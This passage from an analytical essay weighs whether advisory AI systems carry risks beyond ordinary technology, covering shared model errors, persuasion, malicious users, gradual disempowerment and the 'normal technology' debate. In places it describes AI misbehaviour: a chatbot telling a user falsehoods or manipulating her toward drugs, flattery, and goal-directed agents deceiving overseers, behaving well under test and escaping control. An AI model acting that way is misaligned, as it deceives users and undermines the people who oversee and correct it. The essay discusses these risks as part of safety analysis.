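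This is more worrying because, in the experiments, physicians missed planted errors even in short written cases that they could understand. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who think AI's risks are broadly ordinary, describe a fault that was harder to see. A program from the company Epic predicted which hospital patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting what doctors already knew. Nobody could have noticed this from one patient's score.

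The failure did become clear once people compared the scores with what happened to patients, which suggests a good reply to Yudkowsky, that people can test advice without understanding it. A laboratory can make the protein and see what it does, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But testing helps much less when there is only one attempt, as with a plan to end a war, or when the harm would take 20 years to appear.

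### The same error in many places

Suppose two doctors each miss a certain condition in 5% of patients who have it, independently of each other. A patient with the condition who sees both has a one in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) that neither will notice it. If both doctors instead rely on one model that misses the condition in 5% of these patients, the chance rises to one in 20. Each doctor is as accurate as before, but the second now misses every case the first one misses.

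Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this problem. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this risk to argue against policies that would leave only a few companies in control of powerful AI. The experiments with planted errors can't show how common shared mistakes are, because the researchers chose the mistakes and gave them to everyone in a group.

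Older technologies also repeat errors. A faulty brake design can be in a million cars, and one wrong figure in a textbook can mislead a generation of students. A shared fault may be easier to fix, since a developer can correct a model for all its users at once, whereas a thousand doctors with different bad habits would each need retraining. AI therefore differs mainly in scale, and the difference matters most where people use one system to check another without realising that both depend on the same model.

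### A system that models its reader

Unlike a printed map, a chatbot can adapt its explanation to the person reading it. Yudkowsky argued that an instruction such as "describe the consequences to the user" stops sounding harmless once someone tries to program it. The system could be built to predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation, then choose the one that brought her beliefs closest to the truth. A system with that ability could also choose explanations for their other effects on her. If its makers scored it by how well things turned out, it might tell her something false that led her to a good result, and if they scored it by her happiness, it might score highest by persuading her to take drugs.

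Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery are a mild example, since people preferred the chatbots that told them they were in the right. But today's systems don't seem to persuade people mainly by understanding them as individuals. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information about the listener made little difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that many tests of persuasion require no sacrifice from participants, while others require only a small one, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. This is a fair criticism of most of the evidence on political opinions. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, people did give up money because of a supposed AI prediction, but human experts' predictions had a larger effect in the everyday situations. But a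 person can also be harmed by advice that seems to serve his interests. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologising to his brother, he probably thinks the conversation helped him.

### Expert help for people who mean harm

People who regard advisory AI as safe usually count on a human to decide what to do with its answers, but this offers no protection when that human is the one who wants to hurt people. A library book can also inform him, but an AI adviser with expert knowledge can answer his questions and point out his mistakes, so it might help him continue when he would otherwise have given up.

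Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concede that slow adoption does not protect against attackers, because they can start using AI at once, while a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around it. They think the risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security, automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders and control access to dangerous materials.

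The historical comparison is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They are responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee. Defenders can't easily prepare if they don't know which ability will appear next. For a system that only answers questions, this unpredictability seems the most serious of the five differences, because one malicious user could be enough to cause harm even if the system had no goals.

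### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less to spend. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to workers.

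The calculator still left people the more complex task of knowing which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do both, leaving people no more complex task to move into. They also doubt that people would stop the process in time, because losses of human influence in different areas would reinforce each other. For example, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

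Most of this depends on AI replacing workers, so it applies less directly to advisory systems, which leave a person in the job. But if a bank keeps five managers to sign loan decisions that 100 people used to make, the bank no longer depends much on human judgement, even though a human approves every loan. Competition would then push the bank to stop requiring the signatures as well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Their conclusion is much weaker if progress slows, or if AI remains bad at some kinds of work that everyone needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to minding machines. They accept that AI may increase inequality and weaken democracy, but think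 these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Existing evidence doesn't show which forecast is right, because no economy has yet tried to do without most human labour.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The five replies share a broader view of how technology affects society. A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still have major effects. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI to the industrial revolution, not to a hammer or a toothbrush. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI is neutral, and they include entrenched discrimination and mass surveillance among its possible harms. They mainly argue that a long series of steps separates a new capability from its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their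 work. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a survey of about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories first had to redesign their layouts around it. And although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in September 2025, adds that having access to a capability is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

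They would control AI through audits, continuous monitoring, limits on what data and tools a system can reach, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They do not rely on a person approving every output because, like Gwern, they expect that person either to approve outputs without checking them or to lose out to a competitor who skips the check. Companies have some reason to pay for these controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business, and regulators can supply the rest of the incentive. For example, the self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. This argument that the risks are ordinary is more persuasive than the popular one, because the experiments on bad advice do little to weaken it.

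They also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. This includes requiring companies to report incidents, building early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and putting defences where attacks would occur. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter may detect the fraud. They think trying to keep powerful models out of circulation would delay their spread by a few months at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

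AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several parts of the view that AI is a normal technology, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its goals with theirs. The two camps disagree less about present systems. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), people from both agreed that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until a strong form of artificial general intelligence appears, if it ever does.

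### How the argument has fared in 2026

The premise most open to doubt is that AI will not greatly speed up its own development. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, though they admitted in a footnote that such AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework only "unless and until" some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published that November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement as one of its four main subjects. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first test. That result concerns open-ended research, however, and they accept that AI has improved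 rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

The claim that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work also looks less secure than it did. In 2025 the two had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but a year later, in its war on Iran, the US military was using targeting software that included a language model. They had explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis, so this does not refute them, but it does show that their argument omits one of the places where mistakes matter most. Penda also used a language model, AI Consult, in a high-stakes setting, but it introduced the tool cautiously, studied its effects and left the decisions to clinicians, as one would expect if AI were a normal technology.

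The economic part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument has held up better. They note that even Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, sees average growth, unemployment below 5% and rising wages in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Their expectation that supervision would replace approval also fits what happened at Anthropic, where employees built tools to monitor agents whose work they no longer had time to read. It is still unclear whether such supervision catches the serious mistakes.

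Resilience remains largely untried. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts so far underwhelming, and think the United States has become bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say institutions need serious reform. This weakens the practical case for treating AI's risks as manageable, because a risk that competent institutions could manage may still do a lot of damage if the actual institutions don't act.

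### Why systems without goals may still be safer

Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero are much more worried about advanced AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but they think non-agentic systems are far safer than agents. They argue that the danger comes from a system's goals as well as its actions. An agent with a goal may have a reason to deceive the people who could switch it off, and it can behave well in tests because it expects more freedom later. A predictor without goals still makes mistakes, but it has no reason to make the many coordinated mistakes needed to escape human control. Testing a sample of its answers is therefore more likely to reveal how it will behave elsewhere.

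The comparison with ordinary technology can be right even if no non-agentic AI system is neutral. A bail score with a strict cut-off favours detention, but it won't try to stop the county from changing the cut-off, whereas an agent with the same bias and a goal of keeping defendants in jail might.

Leaving a person in charge is less clearly an advantage for everyday errors. If AI Consult had automatically carried out its advice in the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed in Kenya, it would have acted on roughly 80 doubtful pieces of advice. But clinicians failed to fully follow sound advice far more often than that, so removing them might have helped more patients than it harmed. LawZero's argument is strongest for rare and very large harms, where a system's own efforts to avoid correction would be the main danger.

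It also does not address several of the proposed differences. A predictor without goals could give a malicious user an accurate answer, repeat the same mistake in a thousand clinics, or do so much of people's work that institutions stopped needing them. LawZero's plan to avoid training on users' approval would reduce the danger from a system that models its reader. It would do less about advice that nobody can check, since an honest answer can be as hard to verify as a dishonest one.

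### How far ordinary controls would work

Testing, standards, liability and monitoring should handle most shared errors. Hospitals could report mistakes to a common register, as they do with faulty equipment. A standard could require that second opinions in dangerous cases come from a different model. Someone has to compare cases across institutions, because a doctor with one patient could not have discovered that a program underestimated Black patients' needs. If only developers hold the records, regulators would need a right to see them.

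When advice is too complex to check, whether its risks go beyond those of ordinary technology depends on whether people can safely try it first. Drug regulators already require trials of treatments that nobody fully understands, and the same rule would work for a protein or a new alloy. It would not work for advice about whether to start a war, because no earlier trial would be similar enough to rely on and liability would come too late. In such cases, the best safeguard may be a rule that officials act only on recommendations they can defend without referring to the system, although this would sometimes mean rejecting good advice.

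A system that models its reader is harder to control in this way. Developers can test for flattery before release, as Cheng and colleagues did afterwards, and a standard could limit training on users' ratings. Liability would achieve little, because a man who never apologised to his brother would struggle to prove how the chatbot had harmed him. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with social media. People can usually trace a car crash to a fault, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect users, and regulators have been slow to act. The usual controls may therefore fail to prevent such harm for years, even if it is ordinary in kind.

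Those controls also have gaps when a user means harm. A company can monitor people who use a model on its computers, but not those who download one and run it at home. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone willing to commit a serious crime. Much of the protection has to come from others, such as laboratories that screen their customers and hospitals that fix flaws in their software. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such measures as normal policy. Whether they would be enough depends on how much damage one person could do before they were in place, which is uncertain and could change with each new model.

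Product controls would do least about the gradual loss of human influence. Every system might pass its tests and do what its buyer wanted, so there would be no defect to fix and nobody to sue. Governments could monitor the trend, for instance by tracking labour's share of national income, but to reverse it they would have to change who owns AI, how they tax it and which decisions they reserve for people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for this. Their scenario is the least well supported of the five for systems that only advise, since it depends mainly on AI that can do jobs without people.
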